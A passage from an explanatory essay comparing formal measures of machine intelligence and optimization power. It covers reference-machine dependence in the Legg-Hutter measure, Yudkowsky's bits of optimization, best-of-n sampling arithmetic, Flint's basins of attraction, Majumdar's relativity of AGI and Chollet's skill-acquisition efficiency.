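|---|---|---|
| All policies tie | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

The requirement works quite well against the machine on which all policies tie. Every program on that machine is longer than m bits, so for a lifetime of 1,000 cycles the translation is at least 1,000 bits long. The requirement works badly against the dogmatic machine. With ε = 0.01, seven extra bits are enough to run U on the dogmatic machine. Running the dogmatic machine on U takes little more than a description of U if π is as simple as "do nothing". Enforcing the policy for a long time may require a smaller ε, but even an ε of one in a million requires only 20 extra bits.

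The heaven-and-hell prior is just as hard to exclude. At ε = 0.01, every environment in the original lottery keeps at least a hundredth of its weight, which is equivalent to lengthening its program by less than seven bits. A rule strict enough to exclude this prior would also exclude almost any pair of real programming languages, because an interpreter for one language written in another is much longer than seven bits.

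The requirement also needs a trusted machine to start from. Leike and Hutter observe that it "just pushes the choice" back to that machine. If two people start from different machines, each can find the other's choice unnatural, and they can't determine who is right from the length of the translation.

### Languages that resemble the world

Hibbard's own solution is less abstract: environments would be programs in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, with a minimum and a maximum length. The minimum keeps a few tiny programs from dominating the score. The maximum makes the number of environments finite, so the weights don't have to shrink as programs get longer. Hibbard also allows complex environments to count for more than simple ones.

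Hibbard favors numerical operations because people describe the physical world largely with numbers. In a short numerical program, similar actions tend to have similar results, so an agent can learn from similar but not identical situations. Hibbard acknowledges that this skews the environments toward the physical world, and thinks a measure's usefulness depends on how its weighting "abstracts from our world".

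Legg and Veness describe how the measure could change as the reference machine becomes more complex. A very simple machine emphasizes small mathematical and logical problems, like the puzzles in some IQ tests. A moderately complex one might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. In the extreme case, the measure would become a simulation of reality in which each challenge is as likely as it is in the real world.

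So "natural" can mean simple or similar to our surroundings, and these meanings favor different machines. The second meaning gives a good reason to prefer some weightings to others, at least for systems that will act in our world. But that reason depends on facts about the world, and people can disagree about which facts matter. A household robot, for example, faces very different challenges from a program that trades shares. A measure that relied on such facts would no longer be universal in the sense that Legg and Hutter intended.

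### A random walk over machines

Müller tried to identify the natural machines from how easily machines can imitate one another. His idea was that unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, and that this could provide a weighting over machines. In the example of the million coin tosses, the rigged machine can imitate the natural one after reading a single extra bit, while the natural machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one because its program has to contain the whole string.

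To make the idea precise, Müller feeds random bits to a universal machine. After reading some of them, the machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, so the process is a random walk from machine to machine. The easier a machine is to imitate, the more often it should come up. If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it started, those shares, called a stationary distribution, would be a good set of weights. Averaging over all machines with these weights would then give each string a probability that didn't depend on the choice of machine.

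Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. His proof uses an endless chain of these machines. Machine Mᵢ reads the next i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into a fixed ordinary machine, which is why every machine in the chain counts as universal. Otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of moving along the chain is 1/2 at M₁, 3/4 at M₂, 7/8 at M₃, and so on. The product of these chances is about 0.29, so a walk that reaches M₁ has at least that chance of never returning. In the long run, the share of time spent at any one machine shrinks to zero. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because each machine in the chain mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

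Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, a certain string of bits returns every machine in the set to one fixed machine. If the string is ten bits long, that machine gets a probability of at least 1/1,024. But someone has to choose both the string and the machine. Müller also shows that no such set can be the uniquely natural one. If we relabel the outputs of all its machines by a computable rule, we get a set that also has a stationary distribution, and for some rules the new set differs from the original.

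Müller considers this relabelling the deeper problem. To define the complexity of a box of gas, for example, a physicist must describe it as a string of bits. The string could list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, in any of several number formats, and each choice can give a different complexity. The Legg-Hutter formula involves the same kind of choice, because it measures the complexity of an environment's number in a list. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. The proof covers only the random walk, though, and the argument for the broader conclusion is informal. Physics may make some descriptions more natural than others, but using that to choose among them would again rely on facts about our world.

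In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) proves a related result for prediction: averaging over all universal machines, with some weight on each, produces exactly the same predictors as using single machines. Averaging therefore replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights.

Young's method lets the weights change as data comes in. If a computable process generates many separate sequences, the average excess error per sequence approaches zero as the dataset grows, whatever the starting weights. This improves prediction, but to use the method in a measure of optimization power, someone would have to choose the data that the weights are fitted to.

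### Agreement and invariance

If no machine is special, people could still agree on one. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point", an option people can settle on because they expect others to choose it too. Everyone could still write programs in their favorite language, as long as they supplied an interpreter for the agreed machine. The paper argues that the choice of machine then matters little, because the hidden constants in its results stay small.

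Agreeing on a reference machine would make scores comparable, as agreeing on the meter does for lengths. But switching from meters to feet never changes which of two rods is longer, while switching machines can change which of two agents scores higher. The paper's claim is about bounds, and a constant that is harmless in a bound on prediction errors can be large enough to change a ranking. Using an agreed machine may be acceptable, but the machine is still an openly chosen prior, so the measure is not prior-free.

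*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the universal prior as "not an arbitrary choice" and as motivated by first principles, and it treats the Legg-Hutter score as a formal definition of machine intelligence. This is a fair defense of giving more weight to shorter programs, but the first principles don't determine which language the programs are written in, and Leike and Hutter use that freedom to construct their rigged priors. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that adopting the universal prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding. Its main theorem about this prior therefore holds for any machine and encoding.

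*Realism about the external world* (2026) makes this a general rule, under which a theory based on universal machines predicts only what follows on all of them. The rule is sound in mathematics, and many theorems about Kolmogorov complexity satisfy it. But almost none of the Legg-Hutter ranking holds on every universal machine. If X does worse than Y in even one computable environment, a machine that puts nearly all the weight on that environment ranks X below Y. Leike and Hutter prove that any policy that beats another in some environments loses to it in others.

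### Optimality in the long run

Some standards for agents don't depend on the reference machine. One, weak asymptotic optimality, is defined by the gap between the future reward a policy can expect and the most that any policy could expect from the same point on. A policy meets the standard if this gap, averaged over time, shrinks to zero in every computable environment. AIXI doesn't meet it, but BayesExp, a related agent that Tor Lattimore designed to explore more, does. No policy can meet the stronger requirement that the gap itself shrink to zero in every computable environment.

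Leike and Hutter doubt that even the weaker standard is good. An agent can meet it by walking into a trap, a part of the environment with low rewards and no way out. Once the agent is inside, the best possible reward is also low, so the gap between that and the agent's own reward closes. The standard also requires a lot of exploration, including actions to which BayesExp assigns a high probability of being extremely harmful or dangerous.

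The standard is even less useful as a measure of optimization power. A policy either meets it or doesn't, so it can't be used to rank two policies that both meet it. It also has no time limit, so an agent that needs a billion years to become competent can meet it, and no finite test could show whether a system does.

The prior matters less in environments without traps. Leike and Hutter point to a class of environments in which the agent can always return to any earlier situation. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as time passes, maximizing expected reward under its prior will eventually lead it to do as well as possible, and the prior stops mattering. The heaven-and-hell environment is outside this class because its first action is irreversible. Real environments also allow irreversible mistakes, and a test of a real system has to stop after a finite time.

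### How much this matters for ordinary machines

Nobody would choose the dogmatic machine by accident. Each of Leike and Hutter's rigged priors is designed around a particular policy or lifetime, and Hibbard's machine has a chosen environment built into it. These results show that using a universal machine isn't enough to make a measure objective, but not that switching between two sensible programming languages would greatly change how the same agents rank.

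We can calculate how large a lead must be to survive any change of machine within a given limit. If two machines can imitate each other with at most c extra bits, switching between them changes each environment's weight by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. X's sum is its total weighted lead over Y in the environments where X does better, and Y's sum is defined the same way. The switch could shrink X's sum by a factor of 2ᶜ and increase Y's by the same factor, so X is certain to stay ahead only if its sum is more than 2²ᶜ times Y's. For c = 1, that is four times. In the earlier example with two equally weighted environments, X's sum was 0.25 and Y's was 0.2, so a single bit could reverse the order. For c = 7, X's sum would have to be more than 16,000 times Y's. Translations between real languages are much longer than seven bits, so in practice this calculation can't guarantee any ranking.

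But it describes the worst case, in which the new language favors exactly the environments where Y is better. Two languages designed without these agents in mind may differ in ways that mostly cancel out. For ordinary learning algorithms and a fairly natural machine, Legg and Veness expected the choice of machine to be important, but not so important that it makes the test useless. They also expected very powerful agents such as AIXI to score well on any machine if they could practice on sample environments first. Practice would help in the heaven-and-hell case, since an agent that remembered its earlier trials would soon learn to avoid the fatal action. It would not help an agent that can't learn, and the scores would still depend on which machine supplied the samples.

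Their experiment fits this expectation, but all of its machines were versions of the same tiny language. Scoring the same agents on a Lisp-like machine and a Prolog-like one would be a much better test. If the agents ranked in the same order on both, choosing a reference machine would be a modest practical problem for the agents tested, even though no theorem can single one out.

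## Counting how improbable an outcome is

The choice of reference machine matters because the Legg-Hutter formula averages over infinitely many environments. Yudkowsky's measure instead takes one outcome in one world and depends only on how improbable it would be to do at least as well by chance.

### Bits of optimization

To apply the measure, we list the possible outcomes, rank them by the system's goal, and find the share that are at least as good as the one the system achieved. The score is

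bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

Suppose a system reaches the 4th best of 1,024 outcomes. Four outcomes are at least that good, which is 1/256 of the total, so the system scores 8 bits. Each extra bit halves that fraction. Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization* that a system with 20 bits can hit a target that is one in a million.

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable and allows scores from unrelated tasks to be added. If a system hits a one-in-four target (2 bits) in one task and a one-in-eight target (3 bits) in an unrelated task, it has hit a one-in-32 target overall (5 bits). The measure also requires only a ranking of outcomes, not how much better one is than another.

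But the score depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we split each of the 1,020 worse outcomes into four more detailed ones, the list has 4,084 entries. Four of them are still at least as good as the one achieved, so the same result now scores about 10 bits. If we instead split each of the four best outcomes into four equally good versions, 16 of 1,036 entries qualify and the score falls to about 6 bits.

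A probability distribution over outcomes solves this problem, because splitting an outcome also splits its probability. Someone has to supply this distribution, which serves as the baseline. The score uses the probability of doing at least as well under that distribution, and simple counting is the special case in which every outcome on the list is equally likely. Dovetail's page *Optimization* accordingly uses bits only where the states have a probability measure. Dovetail also reserves the term "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics.

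### Physics or a default action as the baseline

One reply is that physics supplies the baseline. Statistical mechanics, which studies systems with huge numbers of particles, has a standard way to weight the particles' possible arrangements. Yudkowsky's main example is similar. A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange them would make a car.

A baseline of randomly arranged atoms is objective, but it is rarely the one we want. A wooden cart and a Corolla both get enormous scores, because randomly arranged atoms would almost never form either. The score also doesn't depend on who did the work. A caretaker who leaves a finished car in a garage overnight gets the same score as the factory that built it, because the final arrangement is the same.

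*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) uses a default distribution, which describes what we would expect if the system did nothing or took some standard action. This handles the caretaker better, because the car would have been in the garage anyway and so the caretaker scores about zero.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a default of this kind to measure the power of an AI adviser. The measure compares how a person's time is divided among situations and actions with and without the adviser's influence. If the person would spend 30% of their time in some situation by default, and the adviser can raise this to 60%, the adviser's power is at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

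However, a default is still a prior, because it assigns probabilities to a counterfactual world that nobody observes. More than one default can also be reasonable. Suppose an AI controller keeps a power grid running for a year. If the default is no controller, the grid might have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of staying up, and the controller scores about 10 bits. If the default is an older controller that would have succeeded 99% of the time, the new one scores about 0.01 bits. A second AI system that schedules repairs and scores 4 bits either way would rank below the new controller under the first default and above it under the second.

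A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible default distribution should make a taco more probable in Berkeley. But to say how much more probable, we would already need to know how hard tacos are to get in each place, which is close to what we wanted to measure. Another commenter replies that Yudkowsky's measure is supposed to depend on an observer's beliefs about a world with no optimizer in it. This makes the measure coherent, but it also means the measure has a prior.

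In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky argues that people tend to treat solutions that are obvious to humans as probable, so a program that finds only those solutions seems to have achieved nothing. Random noise would almost never find the same solutions, so the program scores well when compared with noise. Yudkowsky thinks this tendency helps explain why many people saw no progress in AI.

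*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) makes the prior an explicit input. It defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a goal, an initial distribution over states of the world (the prior), and a number k for optimizing power. When k is 0, the distribution is unchanged, and as k grows, probability shifts toward the states that the goal ranks highest. One such rule, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(k × value) and then rescales the results to sum to 1.

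Suppose there are two states, worth 0 and 1, and k is 1. If the better state starts with a probability of 50%, the Boltzmann optimizer raises it to 73%. If it starts with 0.1%, the same optimizer raises it only to about 0.27%. The prior stops mattering as k grows without limit, which lets Cross and colleagues reserve the word "catastrophic" for goals that lead to disaster from every initial distribution. But real systems have limited power, so their results still depend on the initial distribution.

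Large scores are also hard to check. We would need about a million draws from the baseline to see one result as good as a 20-bit outcome, and about a trillion for a 40-bit outcome. For higher scores, the measurement depends on a model of the baseline that nobody can test directly.

### Results that involve chance

So far each system has produced a single known outcome, but most real systems do better on some occasions than others. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore average the bits over the outcomes an action might produce. This expected score still requires only a ranking of outcomes.

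When chance is involved and scores are averaged, changing the baseline can reverse the order of two systems that pursue the same goal. This can't happen with definite outcomes, as in the delivery-route example. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. A steady system always gets the middle one, while an erratic system is equally likely to get the best or the worst.

| Baseline probabilities (worst, middle, best) | Steady system | Erratic system | Ahead |
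|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.58 bits | 0.79 bits | Erratic |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.32 bits | 1.66 bits | Steady |

In the second row, merely avoiding the worst outcome is already unusual, so the steady system gets a lot of credit for it.

Expected bits also give a positive score to a system that does nothing. If outcomes are finely graded, a system that leaves the baseline unchanged scores about 1.44 bits on average, because lucky outcomes raise the average and no outcome can score below zero to offset them. A comment on the post suggests subtracting the system's expected score against its own distribution of outcomes, which brings the score for doing nothing to zero.

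Relative entropy (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For each outcome, we divide its probability with the system by its probability under the baseline and take the logarithm. We average these logarithms over the outcomes the system produces. The result is zero only if the system doesn't change the distribution. The calculation needs no goal, but without one it can't distinguish an improvement from an equally large change for the worse.

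### The best of 16 answers

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to get better answers from a language model, and it lets us compare these measures exactly. We draw n answers from a base model, rank them with a scoring function, and keep the best. The obvious baseline is a single draw from the base model.

We can place every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the share of the base model's answers that are worse. If there are many possible answers, a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. With n = 16, the best answer lands below a point t only if all 16 answers do, which has probability t¹⁶. Its probability density at t is therefore 16t¹⁵, where the baseline's is 1. The two measures follow from this:

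- **Relative entropy** is the average of ln(16t¹⁵), which equals ln 16 + 15 × the average of ln t. That average is −1/16, so the result is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so this is about 2.6 bits.
- **Expected bits** come from the share of answers that are at least as good, which is 1 − t. The average of −ln(1 − t) is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16, known as the 16th harmonic number. It is about 3.38 nats, or 4.9 bits.

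So the two measures give different results even though they use the same baseline. The subtraction suggested in the comment would give about 3.4 bits.

| Answers drawn (n) | Relative entropy | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 256 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 8.6 | 10.8 |

The gap levels off at about 2.3 bits, and both measures increase as more answers are drawn. For other systems, they can give very different results. If we keep the worst of the 16 answers, relative entropy is still 2.6 bits, but the expected score falls to 0.09 bits. Another model might always give the same middling answer, which the base model gives only once in a million draws. Its relative entropy of about 20 bits is far above that of best-of-16, but its Yudkowsky score of 1 bit is far below.

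The formula for relative entropy also assumes that outcomes are finely graded. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the formula gives an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, and gives them equally often. The best of 16 is almost certainly the good answer, but the true relative entropy is just under 1 bit, and drawing more answers can never raise it above 1. Expected bits also come to almost exactly 1. The formula is accurate when every answer is very improbable. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the paper's bound on the error for n = 16 is less than 0.001 bits.

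### Counting how much better

Neither measure accounts for how much an improvement is worth. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and writes that such an AI is not one to fear.

To take the size of an improvement into account, we need utilities, numbers that describe how strongly a system prefers some outcomes to others. Like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, utilities have no natural zero or unit. If we add 100 to all of them or double them, they still describe the same preferences, so a good measure of optimization power shouldn't change. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel note that Altair ran into this problem when trying to define optimization power by how fast utility rises.

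Their own attempt measures every utility relative to that of the worst possible outcome. The score is the negative logarithm of the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For example, if four equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best one supplies 3/6 of the total, so reaching it scores 1 bit.

This works for any zero and unit, but it depends heavily on the worst outcome. Suppose we add a fifth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening. Relative to this new worst outcome, the other four utilities are 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003. The best outcome now makes up almost exactly a quarter of the total, and the score rises to 2 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's formula pushes the score toward Yudkowsky's original score in such cases, although they write that the addition can make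 it arbitrarily low. They are right that the measure is fragile, since an outcome that never happens can double the score and make the differences between the other utilities almost irrelevant.

John Wentworth proposes turning utilities into a probability distribution by giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the average number of bits needed to encode the outcome under this distribution. This requires no default distribution, but each bit saved is just one extra unit of utility. Doubling every utility doubles the difference in bits between two actions, even though the system's preferences stay the same, so the bits of systems with different goals aren't comparable.

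Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, suggested combining utility with relative entropy. A system gets credit only for the smallest change to the baseline that would have achieved at least as much expected utility. Keeping the worst of 16 answers then earns no positive credit, because the unchanged baseline already does at least as well. But the measure needs both utilities and a baseline, and the score for a mixture of outcomes is no longer the average of their separate scores.

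These attempts either give something up or end in plain expected utility because no other measure has all the properties we want. If a measure averages over outcomes, doesn't depend on the zero or unit of utility, and rises exactly when expected utility rises, it must be expected utility with some rule to fix the zero and unit. For example, we could set the baseline of doing nothing to 0 and the best possible outcome to 1. The baseline then can't affect the order of two systems that pursue the same goal in the same environment. It does affect comparisons between systems with different goals, because it helps set each goal's scale.

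### Outcomes that are easy to reach

An improbable outcome can still be easy to reach. Shane Legg objected in the comments on *Optimization* that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find.

A machine might have 100 dials, each of which has to be in the right 1% of its range. A random setting succeeds once in 100¹⁰⁰ tries, so success is worth about 664 bits. But if a light beside each dial shows which way to turn it, a very simple program can set them all. Guessing a random 40-bit password is worth only 40 bits, but it takes about half a trillion guesses on average. Legg concluded that a high score doesn't indicate a powerful mind.

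Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty of a problem is separate from both optimization power and intelligence. A problem feels easy to people who can see a short program that solves it, but the program still steers the outcome when it runs. We could choose a baseline that makes easy solutions more probable, but "at that point you're bringing your own intelligence into the problem", Yudkowsky wrote.

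This is a consistent position, and for a person worried about an AI system's effects, what the system achieves may matter more than how hard it was to achieve. But Legg's objection shows that the number of bits a system scores on one task is a poor guide to what it could do on another, since the dial program scores 664 bits but could not guess the password.

Water running downhill scores highly for reaching the bottom if we compare its final position with a random one. If the baseline includes gravity, it scores almost nothing, because the water would have ended up there anyway. Changing the baseline in this way does not help with the dials, because they would have stayed where they were without the program. To lower the program's score, we would have to use a simple dial-turning program as the baseline, and we would need a reason to choose that program over a smarter or a more basic one.

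A default baseline can give a very high score to something few people would call a powerful optimizer. *Defining optimization* discusses a bottle cap, which keeps water in a small space when the water could otherwise end up anywhere. If each molecule could end up anywhere in a room a thousand times the volume of the bottle without the cap, keeping them all inside is worth about 10 bits per molecule. Half a liter of water contains about 1.7 × 10²⁵ molecules, so the total is more than 10²⁶ bits.

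### Convergence from many starting points

Flint's account avoids the bottle-cap problem by looking at how a system reaches its outcome, not at how improbable the outcome is. *The ground of optimization* defines a system's "basin of attraction" as the set of starting points from which it moves toward its target, and requires this basin to be larger than the target. A capped bottle fails this test because the water stays where it is. It also can't recover from disturbances, since a molecule placed outside the bottle shows no tendency to go back in.

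A program that calculates square roots passes the test. To find the square root of 2, it starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, it still arrives at about 1.41421. A team building a house also passes, since the builders will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. Billiard balls fail, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. The account doesn't require an optimizer separate from the thing being optimized, so it also covers a tree, which keeps growing toward its full size after losing a branch.

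Flint's account doesn't need a list of outcomes with probabilities, but it still requires several choices, including the extent of the basin. Flint takes the square-root program's basin to include every number that the computer can represent, but the actual basin is smaller. If we overwrite the guess with −5, the program ends up at the negative root, about −1.41421. If we overwrite it with 100, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the guess diverges. Smaller corrections would widen the basin.

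The account also needs a way to compare the sizes of the basin and the target. Flint argues that the universe barely qualifies as an optimizing system, even though it tends toward disorder, because almost all possible arrangements of matter are already disordered. This argument relies on a measure over arrangements, just as Yudkowsky's does. If we instead gave equal weight to broad descriptions such as "contains stars" and "contains only thin gas", the disordered target would look much smaller.

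Every system eventually runs down, so none stays at its target forever. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or judging systems only up to a fixed time. That time limit would need to be long enough to include a slow-growing tree, but a very long one would exclude every system.

The hardest choice is which disturbances to count. Flint accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley meets his definition, but considers it a weak case because a barrier would stop the ball. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so Flint considers the ball and robot together a stronger optimizer. Dovetail also accepts that systems like the rolling ball are optimizers, but finds agents more interesting.

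But the robot also brings new weaknesses. As Flint points out, a tiny change to its memory could make it carry the ball to the top instead, and a ball on its own has no memory to corrupt. Suppose the ball alone never gets past a barrier, while the ball with the robot gets past 90% of barriers but reaches the bottom after only 20% of memory faults. If these are the only disturbances, the system with the robot is more robust overall only when barriers make up more than about 47% of them. To rank the two systems, we have to decide how common each kind of disturbance is, which amounts to putting weights on environments again.

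## The view that ability is relative to chosen tasks and an observer

Every measure so far depends on a choice that another measurer could reasonably have made differently. Relativists think this is because ability itself is relative. On their view, asking how capable a system is in general is like asking how fast a train passenger is moving without saying relative to what. Some relativists argue that a system's ability depends on which tasks are chosen, and others that whether it has a goal at all depends on the observer.

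### General ability as a relation

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) formalizes the claim about tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly everything people can. Majumdar defines it as a relation among an agent, a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a way to score performance, and a budget for computing power, time and other resources. The agent has to meet nine conditions.

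| Condition | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Reach a pass mark on all but a small share of tasks |
| Adaptivity | Reach a pass mark after limited practice within a task |
| Transfer | Do better on new tasks after practicing on others |
| Compositionality | Usually manage combinations of tasks it can do separately |
| Robustness | Lose little when tasks change in permitted ways |
| Autonomy | Succeed at tasks that people state as high-level goals |
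| Tool use | Do better with tools than without them |
| Calibration | Report confidence that matches its success rate |
| Constraint adherence | Rarely break specified rules |

Majumdar's first theorem is that an agent can meet these conditions under one distribution and fail them under another. For example, an agent that does well on one task and badly on a second passes if the distribution puts all its weight on the first task and fails if all the weight is on the second. This shows that breadth depends on the distribution, although a distribution with a single task is an odd setting for a claim about generality. The proof also doesn't check conditions such as transfer, which a suitable pass mark can't guarantee.

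The exception is an agent that reaches the pass mark on every task in the family, which has breadth under any distribution. Majumdar proves a related result for average scores. If any distribution over a finite list of tasks is possible, the average an agent is guaranteed to reach equals its score on its worst task. A guarantee is therefore possible without naming a distribution, but it is very demanding because the agent must do well on every task.

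### What the stronger theorems assume

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make an agent lose its AGI status. The proof moves weight onto a task that the agent fails, but the amount moved has to exceed the failure rate that the breadth condition allows. If agents may fail 5% of tasks, the shift must exceed 5%. A smaller shift is enough only if the agent already fails some tasks. An agent that fails 4% loses breadth when slightly more than 1% of the weight moves to a task it fails, while one that fails 1% can absorb a shift of about 4%. Any pass mark would make agents near the limit fragile in this way.

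The theorem on robustness has a more serious problem. According to the theorem, an agent fails the robustness condition if some permitted change harms its performance on any nonzero share of tasks. The last step of the proof works only if the condition allows no failures. If the condition allows failures on 5% of tasks and the change harms performance on 1%, the agent passes.

The result on transfer is sound but narrower than the abstract suggests. Suppose an agent practices on n tasks and retains I nats of information about them. On average, its score on the practice tasks differs from its score on new tasks by at most √(2I/n). With 2 nats and 100 tasks, that is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new tasks must come from the same distribution as the practice tasks, so the theorem limits how misleading practice scores can be, but not how well skills carry over to a different family of tasks.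 The abstract nevertheless describes it as "ruling out unbounded generalization across task families".

Another theorem concerns an evaluator who sees only a finite sample of tasks, and its argument is that the sample might miss a task that the agent fails. But if that task comes up in 6% of draws, ten draws miss it 54% of the time, and 100 draws only 0.2% of the time. Still, whatever the sample size, some failure rates are too close to the limit for the evaluator to tell which side they are on.

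Majumdar bases the undecidability claim on Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Majumdar concludes that no algorithm can certify AGI, and that plans in which an AI improves itself by certifying its successors are "ill-posed". But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. If the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, a certifier can run the agent on all of them. Certification would be harder with infinitely many tasks, but showing that it is impossible would need a separate proof.

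Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a certifier that always gives an answer and is never wrong. A certifier could approve only the agents it can verify and leave the rest undecided, or it could accept a small error rate, as ordinary testing does. So Majumdar's basic point about naming a distribution holds up much better than the more dramatic results.

### Occam's razor as a way to pick the distribution

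Legg and Hutter name a distribution, the universal prior, and defend it with Occam's razor. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject this defense in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They object that people differ enormously in what they mean by simplicity, and they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They also point out that simple and complex things exist side by side throughout nature and society. Simple rules can help with prediction beyond the training data, which gives machine learning researchers a practical reason to prefer them, but that reason doesn't require the world to be simple.

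The complaint about vagueness is a little unfair, because Legg and Hutter's definition of simplicity is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. The point about complex things is also weak, because a short program can produce a very complicated world. But the main objection is a good one if the weights represent the chance of meeting each environment. Legg and Hutter could reply that the weights only represent how much each environment should count in a test, but they would then have to answer Hibbard, who doubts that Occam's razor applies to test questions.

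Dominitz and Manski note that some decision rules, such as choosing the action with the best worst case, use no probabilities. These rules still require a list of possible environments. In their view, intelligence lies largely in drawing up a realistic list, without assuming things for which there is no evidence or ignoring what people credibly know.

### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

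In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet explicitly specifies a range of tasks instead of searching for a universal distribution. He starts from the observation that developers can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge or giving it huge amounts of practice. For example, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

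Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. The measure uses three quantities for each task, all based on Kolmogorov complexity and all expressed as a share of the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- Generalization difficulty is the share that is missing from both the system's starting state and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training.
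- Priors are the share that the system already contains at the start.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, added up over all the training steps.

A task then contributes

value of the task × skill reached × difficulty / (priors + experience),

averaged over the possible courses of training. Courses that don't lead to sufficient skill contribute nothing. The system's intelligence is the average contribution over all the tasks in the chosen scope.

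Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, so an ordinary test of skill would give them equal scores. Both start with priors of 0.1. The faster learner needs 0.5 of experience, so its ratio is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The slower one has to see the same information repeatedly and needs 1.1, so its ratio is 0.6/(0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5.

This measure is not prior-free, and Chollet doesn't present it as such. The values of the tasks set what Chollet calls the "subjective frame of reference", and changing them can reverse a ranking, as changing the weights did for systems X and Y. The formula also assumes a fixed reference machine. If a solution is 50 bits long and 20 of them are missing, the difficulty is 0.4. Changing the machine so that 30 bits were missing, with the total still 50, would raise the difficulty to 0.6. Ten more missing bits would hardly change the difficulty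 for a solution of 50,000 bits.

### Why human-like starting knowledge

Chollet proposes measuring intelligence on human-relevant tasks because they are the only ones we can currently approach and assess meaningfully. Human intelligence is not universal. People are good at finding short routes through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. They pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but no one is fit enough to function on the surface of Venus.

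A fair comparison within this scope also has to control for what people and machines know at the start. Chollet relies on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with basic assumptions about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and geometry. A test's designer should state these assumptions and require no other knowledge, so the test can't use language, arrows or other things that people learn. A system with more built-in knowledge would have an unfair advantage, and one with less a disadvantage. In Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the test-taker sees a few examples of grids before and after a change and has to infer the rule.

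ARC may still favor people. Gangloff and Hůla (2026) argue in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* that its puzzles reflect human visual conventions, such as using color to mark categories. They instead built Sudoku-like puzzles from a pool of 49 optional rules, and trained models that received the rules either as symbolic descriptions or through two solved examples. On new combinations of familiar rules, the models given descriptions solved 99% of puzzles and those given examples solved 95%. On new rules whose parts had never occurred together in training, the models given examples did better, while those given descriptions did worse than models with no information about the rules. So even in this small family of puzzles, the models' ranking depends on how much weight each kind of novelty gets.

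### Learning speed without a human reference point

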